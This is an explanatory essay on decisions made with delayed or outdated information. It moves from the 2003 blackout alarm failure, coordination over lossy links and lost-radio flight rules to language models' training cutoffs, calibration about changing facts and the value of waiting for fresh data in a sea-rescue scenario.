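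The time when a change-only message arrives also carries information. If a buoy transmits when the wind passes 25 knots and the message arrives at once, the coordinator knows the current wind speed even if the message has almost no content. If it arrives 40 minutes late and has no timestamp, she can't tell when the wind passed 25 knots or what it has done since. *The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (2016) analyses the trade-off between the information in the timing and the information lost through delay. It finds that a controller can keep a system stable on as little as one bit per message if the delay is small enough.

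### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout in North America left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. Earlier that afternoon, the operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, saw no alarms on their screens and assumed the grid was stable.

*August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes how the alarms failed in FirstEnergy's control room. The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm software then stalled while processing an alarm, and new data piled up behind it. Most of the computer system went on collecting correct measurements and sending them to neighbouring companies, so the operators could have seen the actual state of the grid by going through their screens by hand. They had no reason to, because they didn't know the alarms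 had stopped. FirstEnergy's alarm system had no alarm for its own failure, although such systems can include one.

At 14:41 the server running the alarm software failed. A backup server automatically took over the stalled software and failed 13 minutes later. Both failures automatically paged the computer staff, who did not tell the operators. At 15:08 the staff restarted the main server. Its diagnostics showed every expected process running, and the staff believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. The diagnostics worked like a heartbeat that confirmed the processes were running but not that alarms were reaching the operators. A test alarm that had to appear on an operator's screen would have exposed the fault.

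Other displays looked normal too. While the servers were down, the paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, and their pens drew the last valid measurement as a flat line. The task force found no sign that any operator noticed.

Meanwhile, between 15:05 and 15:42, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. The operators got no alarm for any of them, but they did get telephone calls. At 14:32, the neighbouring company American Electric Power (AEP) had called about a line that briefly disconnected at 14:27. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant. Later callers included a nuclear plant that had seen signs of nearby line failures.

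The calls were also evidence about the alarm system. Suppose that an alarm system like this one is dead 1% of the time, that 2% of calls like these are mistaken, and that a working system never misses a disconnected line. One call about a line with no alarm then raises the chance that the system is dead to about one in three, and two independent calls about different lines raise it to 96%. The operators instead used the silence to discount the calls. None of them told the computer staff about the alarms until 15:42. The industry body NERC, in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), assigned the operators part of the blame because they went more than 90 minutes without a new alarm before they began to suspect the software.

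FirstEnergy's regional coordinator, the Midwest grid operator MISO, was silent for a different reason. An analyst there had switched off the automatic runs of a program that estimates the state of the grid so he could fix a data problem. He fixed it but forgot to switch the runs back on before going to lunch. MISO's early-warning tools were effectively out of service from 12:15 until 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade of failures began, so the lack of a warning from MISO was not evidence of safety either.

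Families of people with diabetes had a similar problem in 2019, when Dexcom's Follow service stopped sending alerts. Dexcom makes a patch that monitors blood sugar, and Follow sends readings and alerts to relatives' phones. The alerts stopped around midnight on 29 November, and Dexcom did not tell users until about 11 the next morning, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The patch still worked for the wearer, as MedTech Dive reported, but a parent sleeping in another room could have taken the lack of alerts to mean that their child was safe. The service had still not fully recovered on Monday afternoon, according to Fortune (2019).

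One parent, quoted in ASweetLife's *The Dexcom Follow App Crash, and the Ensuing Outrage*, asked for an alert in the app whenever the servers were down. A server that is down can't send that alert, so the phone app has to raise it when the server's regular heartbeat messages stop arriving. Dexcom's *My system seems to be experiencing an outage. What do I do?* directs users to a status page, which helps only people who already suspect a problem.

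### What each side can know about the other

When two people have to act together, each also needs to know what the other has received. Suppose the coordinator's helicopter is searching a northern area while a pilot on the mainland flies a drone over a southern one. The coordinator and the pilot want to swap areas at 15:00. If only one aircraft moves, both will be in the same airspace.

The drone pilot sends the coordinator the message "swap at 15:00". It arrives, but he can't tell that it did, so he doesn't dare move. The coordinator sends an acknowledgement. Now she doesn't know whether he has received it, and if he hasn't, he won't move. He can acknowledge her acknowledgement, but then he doesn't know whether his reply arrived.

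Computer scientists call this the *coordinated attack problem*. Two generals on separate hills must attack together or lose, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. *Common knowledge revisited* credits the problem to a 1978 work by Gray. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a short proof that no number of messages is enough.

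Suppose some procedure guaranteed that the coordinator and the pilot either both swap or both stay, and that they could swap after k messages had arrived. Whoever sent the last message swaps without knowing whether it arrived. Since the two always act together, the other person must swap even if it didn't arrive, so k − 1 messages would have been enough. Repeating the argument removes every message, which means the two would swap without communicating. But they had no plan to swap before the first message, so the procedure can't exist.

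The two sides lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Each message that arrives adds at most one of these levels. Halpern and Moses prove that when any message might be lost, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages. For example, if both sides share a perfect clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

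Uncertain delay can prevent common knowledge even on a link that never loses messages. If a message arrives either immediately or after one minute, and nobody can tell which, each further round of "he knows that she knows" takes another minute, so the two sides never reach common knowledge. If they share a clock, and the message includes its sending time and is certain to arrive within a minute, its contents become common knowledge one minute after that time. This solution doesn't work on the coordinator's link, which has no guaranteed maximum delay.

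Although the proof rules out a guarantee, Halpern and Moses note that a procedure can make it highly probable that if one side attacks, the other will too. Suppose the link loses half of all messages, independently. The drone pilot sends the order ten times and moves at 15:00 regardless, and the coordinator moves if she receives any copy. The chance that all ten get lost is 1 in 1,024. If the link fails in long outages, though, ten copies sent in the same minute may be little better than one. Spreading them over time or sending some by another route would be better.

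The pilot could also wait for an acknowledgement before moving. If the order gets lost, both aircraft stay where they are, which is safe. But if the acknowledgement gets lost, only the helicopter moves. Waiting therefore changes which aircraft might enter the other's area, but doesn't remove the risk.

The coordinator and the pilot can avoid the problem by moving one aircraft at a time. The pilot lands the drone and reports the southern area clear. The coordinator sends the helicopter there only when she receives that report, and then reports the northern area clear. The drone takes off again only when the pilot receives her report. A lost message delays the swap but can't put both aircraft in one area. The swap takes longer this way, and one area may go unsearched during an outage.

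Researchers disagree about how far the impossibility result applies to people. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, accept that perfect coordination requires common knowledge, and review a weaker condition called *common p-belief*. Under this condition, each person believes the fact with probability at least p, believes with probability at least p that the other does too, and so on. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argues that it can be rational to coordinate where the standard models predict that nobody will. He attributes the models' prediction to their assumption that people have common knowledge of each other's rationality. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) studies attacks in which timing is the difficulty, and gives examples in which success is guaranteed after two messages. None of these results guarantees the coordinator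 success on a link that may lose every message, but a small chance of failure may be acceptable if acting alone only wastes fuel.

### Orders that arrive too late

An order can also go wrong because it is based on conditions that have since changed. During the 2003 blackout, AEP asked its regional coordinator, PJM, at 15:35 to start work on relieving an overloaded line, unaware that another FirstEnergy line had failed three minutes earlier. At 15:36 MISO called FirstEnergy to discuss what would happen if the line that had already failed were lost. The overloaded line disconnected for good at 15:41, while AEP and PJM were still discussing how to relieve it.

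Each of these requests was sensible given what the caller had last seen. The rescue centre could face the same problem. Suppose the system on the mainland recommends at 14:00 that the helicopter search the northern half of the area, because its latest information shows the helicopter there. The message arrives at 14:50, after the crew has finished the north and flown south. Following it would send them back over water they have already searched.

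The coordinator can catch the mistake if the system states its assumptions in the message, for instance "based on your 13:40 report, with the helicopter in the north", because she can then check whether they are still true. With only a sending time, she would know that the message is old, but not which part of it has become wrong. When she replies, she should also include the time of the last message she received, so that the system can determine which recommendations she has seen.

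### Rules agreed before contact is lost

A pilot who loses radio contact in cloud can't ask air traffic control where to go, and the controller can't tell her. She still has to stay clear of other aircraft. The American rule for this, in the eCFR's *IFR operations*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, settles her actions in advance. If she can continue in conditions good enough to fly by sight, she does so and lands as soon as practicable. Otherwise the rule fixes three things:

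- **Route.** She follows the route in the last clearance she received. If the controller was steering her by radar, she flies directly to the point or route that he specified. If she has no assigned route, she uses the one he told her to expect, and failing that, the one in her flight plan.
- **Altitude.** On each part of the route she flies at the highest of three altitudes: the last one assigned, the minimum for instrument flight there, and the one the controller told her to expect.
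- **Timing.** If her clearance ends where an approach to landing begins, she starts down as close as possible to the time at which the controller said to expect further clearance. If he gave no time, she uses the arrival time calculated from her flight plan.

In an example from the FAA, a pilot's assigned altitude is 7,000 feet, but the next part of her route has a minimum of 9,000. She climbs to 9,000 when she needs to, and later returns to 7,000 on a part where the minimum is 5,000. The controller can work out the same climb and descent without hearing from her.

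This is possible because everything in the calculation existed before the radio failed: the clearance, the flight plan, the published minimum altitudes and the time. The pilot and controller both learned the rule in advance and have clocks, so they don't need to reach a new agreement over a broken link.

The rule is weak when the last message may not have arrived. If the controller assigned a new route just as the radio failed, he may not know whether the pilot received it. The rule refers to the last clearance she *received*, so he has to keep other aircraft away from both routes until he sees which one she takes. The rescue centre has the same problem if no one acknowledged the mainland's last search area.

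Both sides also have to know that the rule is in force. According to the FAA's *Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, the pilot changes the setting of her transponder, which replies to radar signals, so the controller can learn of the failure without the voice radio.

When there is no second route, the two sides can use silence as a signal. Halpern and Moses describe a procedure for two computers with synchronised clocks. Each sends "OK" at time 0, and at every later step sends another "OK" only if it has received all the earlier ones on time. If the first computer's message at time 0 is lost, the second notices at time 1 and sends nothing, and the first notices that silence by time 2. After any loss, both sides know within one step of each other that the link has failed. Both can then start a plan they agreed on beforehand, although they could not have used the same messages to agree on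 a new plan with certainty.

In this strict form, a single lost message stops the exchange for good. A rescue service would want the exchange to continue after a few losses, though this lengthens the period in which one side has switched to the agreed rule and the other hasn't. Its rule might be that after 30 minutes without a message, the coordinator keeps to the last search area she acknowledged, moving and widening it at a rate set in advance, and after two hours switches to her own plan. Her broader outage procedure would build on that rule. The system on the mainland could use the same rule to calculate where the helicopter is probably searching. When the link recovers, its first recommendation would start from there instead of from the situation at 14:00.

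## Language models working from old information

The rescue centre's drift model uses readings that each have a time attached. A large language model, a program trained on a lot of text to answer in ordinary language, often gives information without a time. Suppose the coordinator is using one, and at 14:00 it writes, "The lifeboat at the north harbour is on call today. It can do 25 knots and the wind is only 18 knots, so it can reach the search area within an hour."

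This answer contains information of three different ages. The boat's speed comes from the model's **training data**, which its developer finished collecting more than a year ago. The duty roster is a **retrieved document**. Software found a month-old copy in the centre's files and added it to the model's input. The wind speed is a **tool result**. The model queried a weather service at 11:30, earlier in the same session, and has reused the reply. Remarks can also go out of date, such as a comment by the coordinator at 11:00 that the helicopter was refuelling.

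The boat's speed is the oldest item but almost certainly still right, while the wind speed is the newest and the most likely to be wrong. The coordinator can't tell this from the answer, which states everything as a present fact.

### The training cutoff

A model's *training cutoff* is the date its developer stopped collecting training data. Developers usually publish one date for the whole model, but its knowledge of a particular subject may end much earlier. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) calls this earlier date the *effective cutoff*.

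"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" measured how well various models predicted the text of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, using a version of each article from every month between April 2016 and April 2023. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month whose versions it predicts best. The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff was in mid-2019.

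The researchers traced the gap to the training data. Much of it came from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and a batch collected in 2023 contains many pages written years earlier. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it missed many old versions that differed only slightly from each other. Models trained on a dataset with three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia had an effective cutoff of March 2020, as intended.

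Other tests ask a model for facts instead of measuring which wording it has absorbed. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dated facts about the American economy. Llama-3.3-70B's developer gives its cutoff as December 2023, but the model's accuracy fell to the level of guessing on facts from after mid-2021. People keep writing about an event for years, so the training data probably contains the least text about the last months before a cutoff, and knowledge of exact monthly figures may be the first to suffer. The published cutoff is therefore best read as the latest date the model's own knowledge could reach.

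Asking a model for its training cutoff often produces a wrong date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoffs given by developers, the cutoffs given by the models themselves and the cutoffs measured by testing. Claude 3 Opus gave a cutoff in 2021, while its developer gave August 2023 and the test found changes in its knowledge at April and August 2023. Most of the models listed also gave a date that was too early.

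### Why confidence need not fall with age

A 2023 article containing the sentence "Ms Lind is the transport minister" will read the same in 2026, even if she has left the post. A language model learns to predict such sentences as written, and few such sentences indicate when they will stop being true.

The model may also have no information about how much time has passed. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models openings such as "In 1960 there", varying the year, and checked whether the next word was more likely to be a past-tense verb such as "was" or a present or future one such as "will". The model's implicit present is the first year for which the past tense is no longer more likely. In 13 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, it was on average about ten months from the end of the training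 data. Models with that further training also gave a year close to their cutoff when asked directly. A model therefore tends to treat its training data as current unless someone supplies the date.

Testing adds a third pressure because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A model that is 10% sure of an answer would average 0.1 points by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined use this kind of grading. They argue that tuning models to do well on such tests produces models that guess.

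They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A right answer then earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability p expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so guessing pays only above 90% confidence.

A model can lose points for a correct answer if a test's answer key is out of date. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) lists questions with outdated answers in widely used tests. One from 2017 asks for the current Attorney General for England and Wales. The answer key gives Dominic Grieve, but by 2025 the right answer was Richard Hermer.

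### Three facts, a year after the cutoff

A well-calibrated model would treat facts differently depending on how fast they change. Suppose it was 98% sure of each fact below at its training cutoff, and a year has passed.

| Question | What happens in a year | A calibrated answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the molar mass of water? | It doesn't change | "18.015 grams per mole." |
| Who is the transport minister? | Ministers in this country stay 2.5 years on average | "Ms Lind was minister a year ago. There is about a two-in-three chance that she still is." |
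| What is the company's share price? | It typically moves by about 30% | "It was 100 euros a year ago. It is now probably between 60 and 165 euros, but I don't have the current price." |

The minister's figure uses the same decay formula as the airfield that never reopens. With a rate of 0.4 departures a year, the chance that she is still in office after one year is e^(−0.4), or 67%, and multiplying by the original 98% gives 66%. If the model's knowledge of this country's politics ends two years before the published cutoff, three years have passed and the figure falls to 30%. A constant rate is also a poor assumption if an election was due during the year, or if she holds a fixed term that hasn't ended.

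The share price behaves more like the drifting boat. It is almost certainly no longer exactly 100 euros, so the useful answer is a range (here a 90% range, ignoring any general rise in prices). Someone who wants to trade needs the current price instead.

Some systems give every fact the same decay rate. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system for running AI agents that, by default, halves its confidence in a stored fact every 30 days. After a year, its confidence in the molar mass of water would have fallen from 98% to about 0.02%, while its confidence in a share price stored yesterday would have barely changed. The score can help decide which memories to look at first, but nobody should read it as a probability.

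A system that uses the same time scale to discount every type of fact by age can rank facts in the wrong order. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives the example of a cancer patient whose record contains a genetic test from 160 days ago and blood pressure readings from about 100 days ago. With a single 90-day time scale, the system ranks the blood pressure readings above the mutation found by the test, even though the mutation is permanent. The paper's proposed method learns a separate time scale for each type of fact and ranks the mutation above the readings.

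### Whether confidence falls where knowledge ends

Qian and colleagues' test is the most direct check on whether a model stops being confident when asked about facts beyond its knowledge. It uses 2,226 facts from 1999 to 2026: monthly economic figures, share prices of 50 large companies and interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. For each fact, the model first tries to pick the right value from a short list. In a separate question, it picks both a value and a statement that it knows the answer or is guessing. To measure accuracy, the researchers left out numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Guessing would score about 27% on the remaining facts.

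GPT-5 got 76% of those facts right but claimed to know only 38% of them. When it said it didn't know, it was still right 61% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B had the opposite fault near the end of its knowledge. It claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023, more than a year after the point where its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The coordinator couldn't rely on either model's claims to tell where its knowledge ended, and she couldn't correct for the error without knowing which model she had.

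Each of these facts has a fixed date. The inflation rate for June 2023 doesn't change after it is published, so the test shows whether a model recognises where its knowledge ends, but not whether it allows for later change. Other work on calibration doesn't test this either. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), for example, excludes claims whose truth changes over time.

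Pletenev and colleagues tested whether the probabilities that models assign to their own words show more uncertainty when the answer to a question changes over time. They used 400 questions, half with lasting answers and half with answers that change. In 11 open models, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the type of question was only 0.17 to 0.35. Low uncertainty in a model's output is therefore weak evidence that its answer is still true.

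### When old and new sources disagree

A model that has learned both an old fact and its replacement may still answer with the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open models only on facts for which the model could produce the newer answer when given a cue about time. Without the cue, the models still preferred the older answer in 4% to 10% of these cases. The cue shifted probability towards the newer answer in all four models. The experiment tested memory alone, so it doesn't show whether a retrieved document would have corrected the old answer.

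When documents carry dates, models can instead be biased toward newer ones. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o, to rank passages by relevance, and changed only the dates attached to them. Passages with newer dates moved up the rankings, in one case by 95 places. When models chose between two equally relevant passages, adding dates reversed up to a quarter of their choices.

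The right document is the one that applied on the date the question is about. This is often the newest one, as when this month's duty roster replaces last month's, but a question about the past may need an older one. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested whether nine models could identify which version of the law governed each of a set of legal cases. All nine scored above 70% when the newer version applied and below 25% when the older one did. Most of the errors came from applying new law to old cases, even though the models were in their reasoning modes. An investigator who asked such a model which safety rules applied to the missing boat last year could well get this year's rules.

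Search software can also return the wrong edition of a document, because it typically looks for text with a similar meaning, and two editions of a roster mean nearly the same thing. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) makes this point about customs notices in Bangladesh, where a new notice replaces an earlier duty rate from a stated date. Its test checks dates separately, so an answer can't pass if it describes the wrong version of the right rule.

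A language model can still answer incorrectly when its search returns the newest document first. In *StaleBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents retrieve stored facts, two memory systems returned the same top result for every query, but when the model reading the results couldn't see their dates, its scores with the two systems differed by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another. Outdated versions further down the list can contradict the top result, and how much this harms accuracy depends on the order of the results and whether the year is shown. Deleting replaced facts avoids the contradiction, but only if the software can recognise that two entries describe the same thing and receives them in the right order.

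### Agents that miss the passage of time

An *agent* is a language model that can take actions, such as querying a weather service or booking a room. To reuse the 11:30 wind reading safely, an agent has to take into account that two and a half hours have passed and that wind changes in that time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do this.

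The researchers built 1,864 conversations from 76 scenarios, ranging from airline baggage rules to intensive-care monitors. In each one, the agent has already fetched some information when the user asks a question that depends on it. The researchers made three versions of every conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before that question. The typical gaps were three seconds, three minutes and three hours for fast-changing scenarios, and three minutes, three days and three months for slow ones. At least five people judged whether the agent should answer directly or query again.

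The score is the average of two rates: how often the agent queried when people wanted it to, and how often it refrained when they didn't. An agent that always queries, or never does, scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, some models improved, but none scored above 65%. The researchers had kept only the 3,016 cases in which people's preference was clear, so the models were failing on the easier decisions. However, the score measures agreement with human judgement in largely synthetic conversations, not how often stale information would have caused harm.

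When given timestamps, most models queried more often overall, even when people saw no need. They also queried more in conversations with more messages, regardless of how much time had passed. Message count is a poor guide for the rescue centre, where a wind reading is still fresh after ten messages in two minutes but out of date when a single message follows a three-hour silence. The researchers examined the Qwen3 models' written reasoning, which mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

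An agent may also rely too much on its own earlier statements. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models had almost no confidence in some wrong answers when a user had supplied them, but up to 60% confidence when the same answers appeared as their own. The experiment didn't involve elapsed time, but it suggests that in a long session, a model could mistake its own 11:30 statement about the wind for confirmation at 14:00.

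The models in the elapsed-time test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *Words to World* (2026) tested agents, including some built on Claude Opus 5, in a simulated home where they had to recheck conditions after acting and cancel scheduled actions that had become unsafe. It still found failures, but the tasks differ, so the two sets of results can't show how much agents have improved.

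### How well the remedies work

Telling a model the date is easy and necessary, because it can't work out how old information is without it. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a different year in the instructions, the models they tested named that year 94.6% of the time when asked, but changed their verb tense to match it only 1.7% of the time. The coordinator therefore shouldn't assume that a model that states today's date correctly has allowed for it in the rest of its answer.

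Cheng and colleagues also tried writing the elapsed time beside each message ("2 minutes passed") so that the model didn't have to subtract timestamps, but most models did no better than with timestamps alone. A general reminder to be aware of the time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most others.

**An "as of" instruction** tells the model to answer as if it were a certain date. Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the month before each outcome. Its claims of already knowing the outcome dropped from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. The instruction changed what the model said about its knowledge without removing that knowledge. Likewise, telling a model to answer "as of today" can't supply facts it never learned. An "as of" label on the answer is more useful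 to the coordinator, if software copies the date from the source instead of letting the model guess it.

The phrase can also help settle conflicts between documents. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) describes a procedure in which the model first lists the answer each document supports, then chooses the one that best fits the question as of a given year. This makes the disagreement visible, but the legal cases above show that a model can have the relevant date and still choose the wrong version.

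Retrieval gives a model newer documents to use in place of what it learned in training, so it works only if the documents are kept current. *ChurnBench* (2026) tested an agent that worked from a store of saved data, with 180 tasks in each condition. When the store was a day old, stale data caused seven errors with or without scheduled refreshes. When it was 28 days old, switching off the scheduled refreshes raised the number of errors elevenfold. The schedule set a lifetime for each kind of data, such as one day for fast-changing items and 30 days for contract terms. This applies the decay idea without relying on the model to track the time.

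Kalai and colleagues add that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If a search finds nothing conclusive, ordinary grading still rewards a confident answer over "I don't know".

Further training produced the largest improvement in the elapsed-time experiments. Cheng and colleagues trained five open models on examples of when people would and wouldn't query again, and all five improved greatly on scenarios they hadn't seen. The largest had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the experiment doesn't show how much training would help larger models.

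Training a model to abstain correctly is harder for old facts. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) treats each question about time as either having a correct answer or being unanswerable, and expects the model to decline the unanswerable ones. The question about the transport minister falls between the two. Declining would withhold a name that is probably right, but giving the name without a date would hide a one-in-three chance that it is wrong.

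### The cost of too much caution

A developer could make a model look safe by having it add "this may be out of date" to every answer. The coordinator would learn nothing from the warning, because it would appear beside the molar mass of water as well as the share price. In GPT-5's results, 61% of the answers that the model said it didn't know were right, so she would lose many correct answers if she discarded them all.

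Repeated queries use time and bandwidth. Suppose a new wind reading takes two minutes over the failing satellite link, and a plan based on the wrong wind would waste 20 minutes of flying. Querying again is worthwhile if the chance that the wind has changed enough to matter is above 2/20, or 10%. That chance is probably below 10% one minute after the last reading and probably above it after two and a half hours. To tell the two cases apart, the agent or the software around it needs an estimate of how fast the wind changes.

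### A model with no connection

Suppose the satellite link fails completely and the coordinator turns to a small language model on a laptop at the rescue centre. The model can't search the web or repeat a query, so it has only its saved files and training data. But the laptop's clock still works, so ordinary software can calculate how long ago the model's training cutoff was and how old each saved document is.

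The software also needs to recognise which questions have answers that change. Pletenev and colleagues trained a small classifier for this that is suitable for computers with limited power. It scored 0.91 on 1,270 test questions in seven languages, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.64. Twelve general language models given the same task directly scored between 0.37 and 0.88, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.81. The classifier could flag the question about the minister even if the laptop's model gave no sign of uncertainty. But it only separates lasting answers from changing ones, so someone would still have to specify how much faster a share price changes than the holder of a ministerial post.

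The flag is also a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. When the researchers added it to existing estimates of a model's uncertainty, the estimates improved on some sets of questions and worsened on others. These results may understate the flag's benefit, because those sets contain old answer keys, like the one about the Attorney General, and an outdated answer would often have counted as correct.

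When the offline model does decline to answer, it should give the real reason. *SEAT* (2025) shows a model's replies to questions about events after its cutoff. Asked what role Rosen Zhelyazkov took on 16 January 2025, the day he became Bulgaria's prime minister, the model replied that it "couldn't find any information" and that the information might not be publicly available. This sounds as if the model had run a search. In a similar reply, the model suggested that the user might have the facts wrong. A coordinator who got such a reply about a newly opened harbour might conclude that the harbour didn't exist. She would know to phone someone if the model had instead said, "My information ends before that date, and I can't check."

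Questions that mention a recent date are easier to handle because software can compare that date with the model's training cutoff. "Which harbours can refuel the helicopter?" contains no date, so the model may give a fluent answer that was right two years ago. The centre's best protection against this is to save dated copies of its rosters, charts and harbour lists while the link is up. The laptop can then answer from a list that is two days old and record what it couldn't check, so that it sends those queries first when the link returns.

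## What an uncertainty signal should contain

Suppose the satellite link recovers at 14:00 just long enough for the mainland system to send the coordinator one message. The system has calculated a 70% chance that the boat is in area A of the sea. Before she sends her only helicopter, she needs to know how much that 70% might change if she waited.

### Two forecasts of 70%

One system has records of 1,000 similar boats, 700 of which drifted into the equivalent of area A. Another has records of ten, seven of which did. Both systems forecast a 70% chance. Then each receives ten new records, in which only two boats drifted that way. The first forecast falls to 69.5% (702/1,010) and the second to 45% (9/20).

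The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a probability its *weight*. *Resilience*, a related idea that the philosopher Brian Skyrms discussed in a 1977 paper, is how little someone should expect a probability to move when new evidence arrives. *Credal resilience*, an entry on the EA Forum discussion site, gives the example of a person who has considerable evidence that a coin is fair. After seeing four heads in a row, she will still put the chance of another head close to 50%. Someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely would put it at 83% after the same four heads.

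Weight and resilience usually go together, but not always. A forecast from 1,000 records has a lot of weight, but it isn't resilient if a patrol aircraft is about to sweep area A with radar, because the results could change it. Even a guess from three records may be very resilient if nobody can learn anything more before dark.

Resilience describes how far a probability may move, not in which direction. If a system that states 70% expects the next observation to raise that to 80% on average, it should already be stating 80%. The probabilities that a system stating 70% might give in an hour must therefore average 70%, however widely they are spread.

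### Act now or wait

Suppose that sending the helicopter to area A gains 10 points if the boat is there and loses 15 if it isn't, because the crew would burn the fuel they need to search elsewhere. Keeping the helicopter at base scores 0. At 70%, the expected gain from sending it is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5.

The coordinator could instead wait an hour for fresh data, which costs 1 point because the people on the boat are getting colder. If the data would change nothing, she would send the helicopter anyway, an hour late, and expect 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. She should go now. If the data would settle the question, she would send the helicopter only if the boat was there, and expect

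0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − 1 = 6.

She should wait. The probability, gains and losses are the same in both cases, so the 70% alone can't be enough for her to decide.

Most real data falls between these extremes. The expected gain from sending the helicopter is zero when the chance that the boat is in area A is 60%, so sending it is worthwhile only above that. Fresh data can therefore help only if it might push the chance below 60%.

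| What an hour's wait would do to the 70% | Expected gain from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it unchanged | 1.5 | Go now |
| Move it to 60% or 80%, equally likely | 1.5 | Go now |
| Move it to 50% or 90%, equally likely | 2.75 | Wait |
| Settle it at 0% or 100% | 6 | Wait |

The EA Forum entry notes that new information is usually worth more when a probability has low resilience. The second row is an exception. The forecast will certainly move by ten points, but the coordinator would send the helicopter either way, so the information is worth nothing to her. With two equally likely results, the data would have to move the probability by more than 18 points to justify waiting an hour.

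On a failing link, the data may also never arrive. Suppose the data that would settle the question arrives within the hour with probability r, and she sends the helicopter if it doesn't. Waiting is then worth 7r + 2.5(1 − r) − 1, which is more than the value of sending the helicopter now only if r is above 22%. A system that recommends waiting should therefore estimate the probability that the data will arrive in that time.

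Governments face the same choice with secret intelligence. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) asked what it should mean for an analyst to have "confidence" in a probability. One of their answers is *responsiveness to new information*, which is low when a probability is resilient. They stress that responsiveness depends on what investigators can find out with the time and resources available, not on what someone could learn in principle.

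Their main example is the search for Osama bin Laden. In autumn 2010, intelligence officials told President Obama that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and Obama asked for other ways to find out who was inside. None of them provided a definite answer. By the following spring, the officials had run out of feasible methods, and the risk that the occupants would leave was growing. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that responsiveness was the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed, and that this change led Obama to act.

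In 2007, President Bush chose not to attack a suspected Syrian reactor at al-Kibar, although analysts were almost certain that it had a military purpose. They believed it was years from producing weapons-grade material, so waiting carried little risk and more information could be gathered. This case is less clear because the CIA's director recalled that Bush gave a different reason. Bush's policy allowed a pre-emptive strike only against an imminent threat, and the analysts had low confidence that a weapons programme existed. Both accounts rest largely on officials' memoirs, which are weak evidence of a president's main reason for a decision.

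### One number, a range, or a number with its basis

The simplest proposal is to send **a single probability** with every source of doubt averaged in. Suppose the system can't tell whether the right figure is 50% or 90%, and considers them equally likely. Sending the helicopter loses 2.5 on average in the first case and gains 7.5 in the second. The average of the two is a gain of 2.5, the same as for a well-founded 70%. If the decision can't be postponed, the coordinator needs only the averaged probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser report that most decision theorists think it is a mistake to prefer a well-founded 70% to a shaky one in such a choice.

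But the coordinator can often postpone the decision, and then the single figure leaves out information she needs. She also can't combine the forecast with anything she learns herself if she has only that figure. If a fisherman calls to say he saw a sail outside area A, she should revise a 70% forecast based on ten records much further than one based on 1,000.

**A range of probabilities**, such as "50% to 90%", shows that the evidence is limited. Philosophers who favour *imprecise probabilities* argue that a person with little evidence has no grounds for choosing 70% over 65%, and that she would be claiming knowledge she doesn't have if she gave an exact figure. The coordinator can also see that the break-even point of 60% lies inside the range, so the decision is still open.

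A range of probabilities doesn't determine what she should do. Preparing for the worst probability in the range means keeping the helicopter at base, while hoping for the best means sending it, so she needs a further rule to choose between them. She also can't tell whether waiting would narrow the range, because two experts who disagree may go on disagreeing whatever happens in the next hour.

A very wide range may never narrow at all. Suppose a system knows nothing about where such boats drift and therefore allows every possible starting opinion. A starting opinion can be written as a imaginary records of boats inside the area and b imaginary records of boats outside it. After nine of ten real boats have drifted inside, the probability is

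(9 + a) / (10 + a + b).

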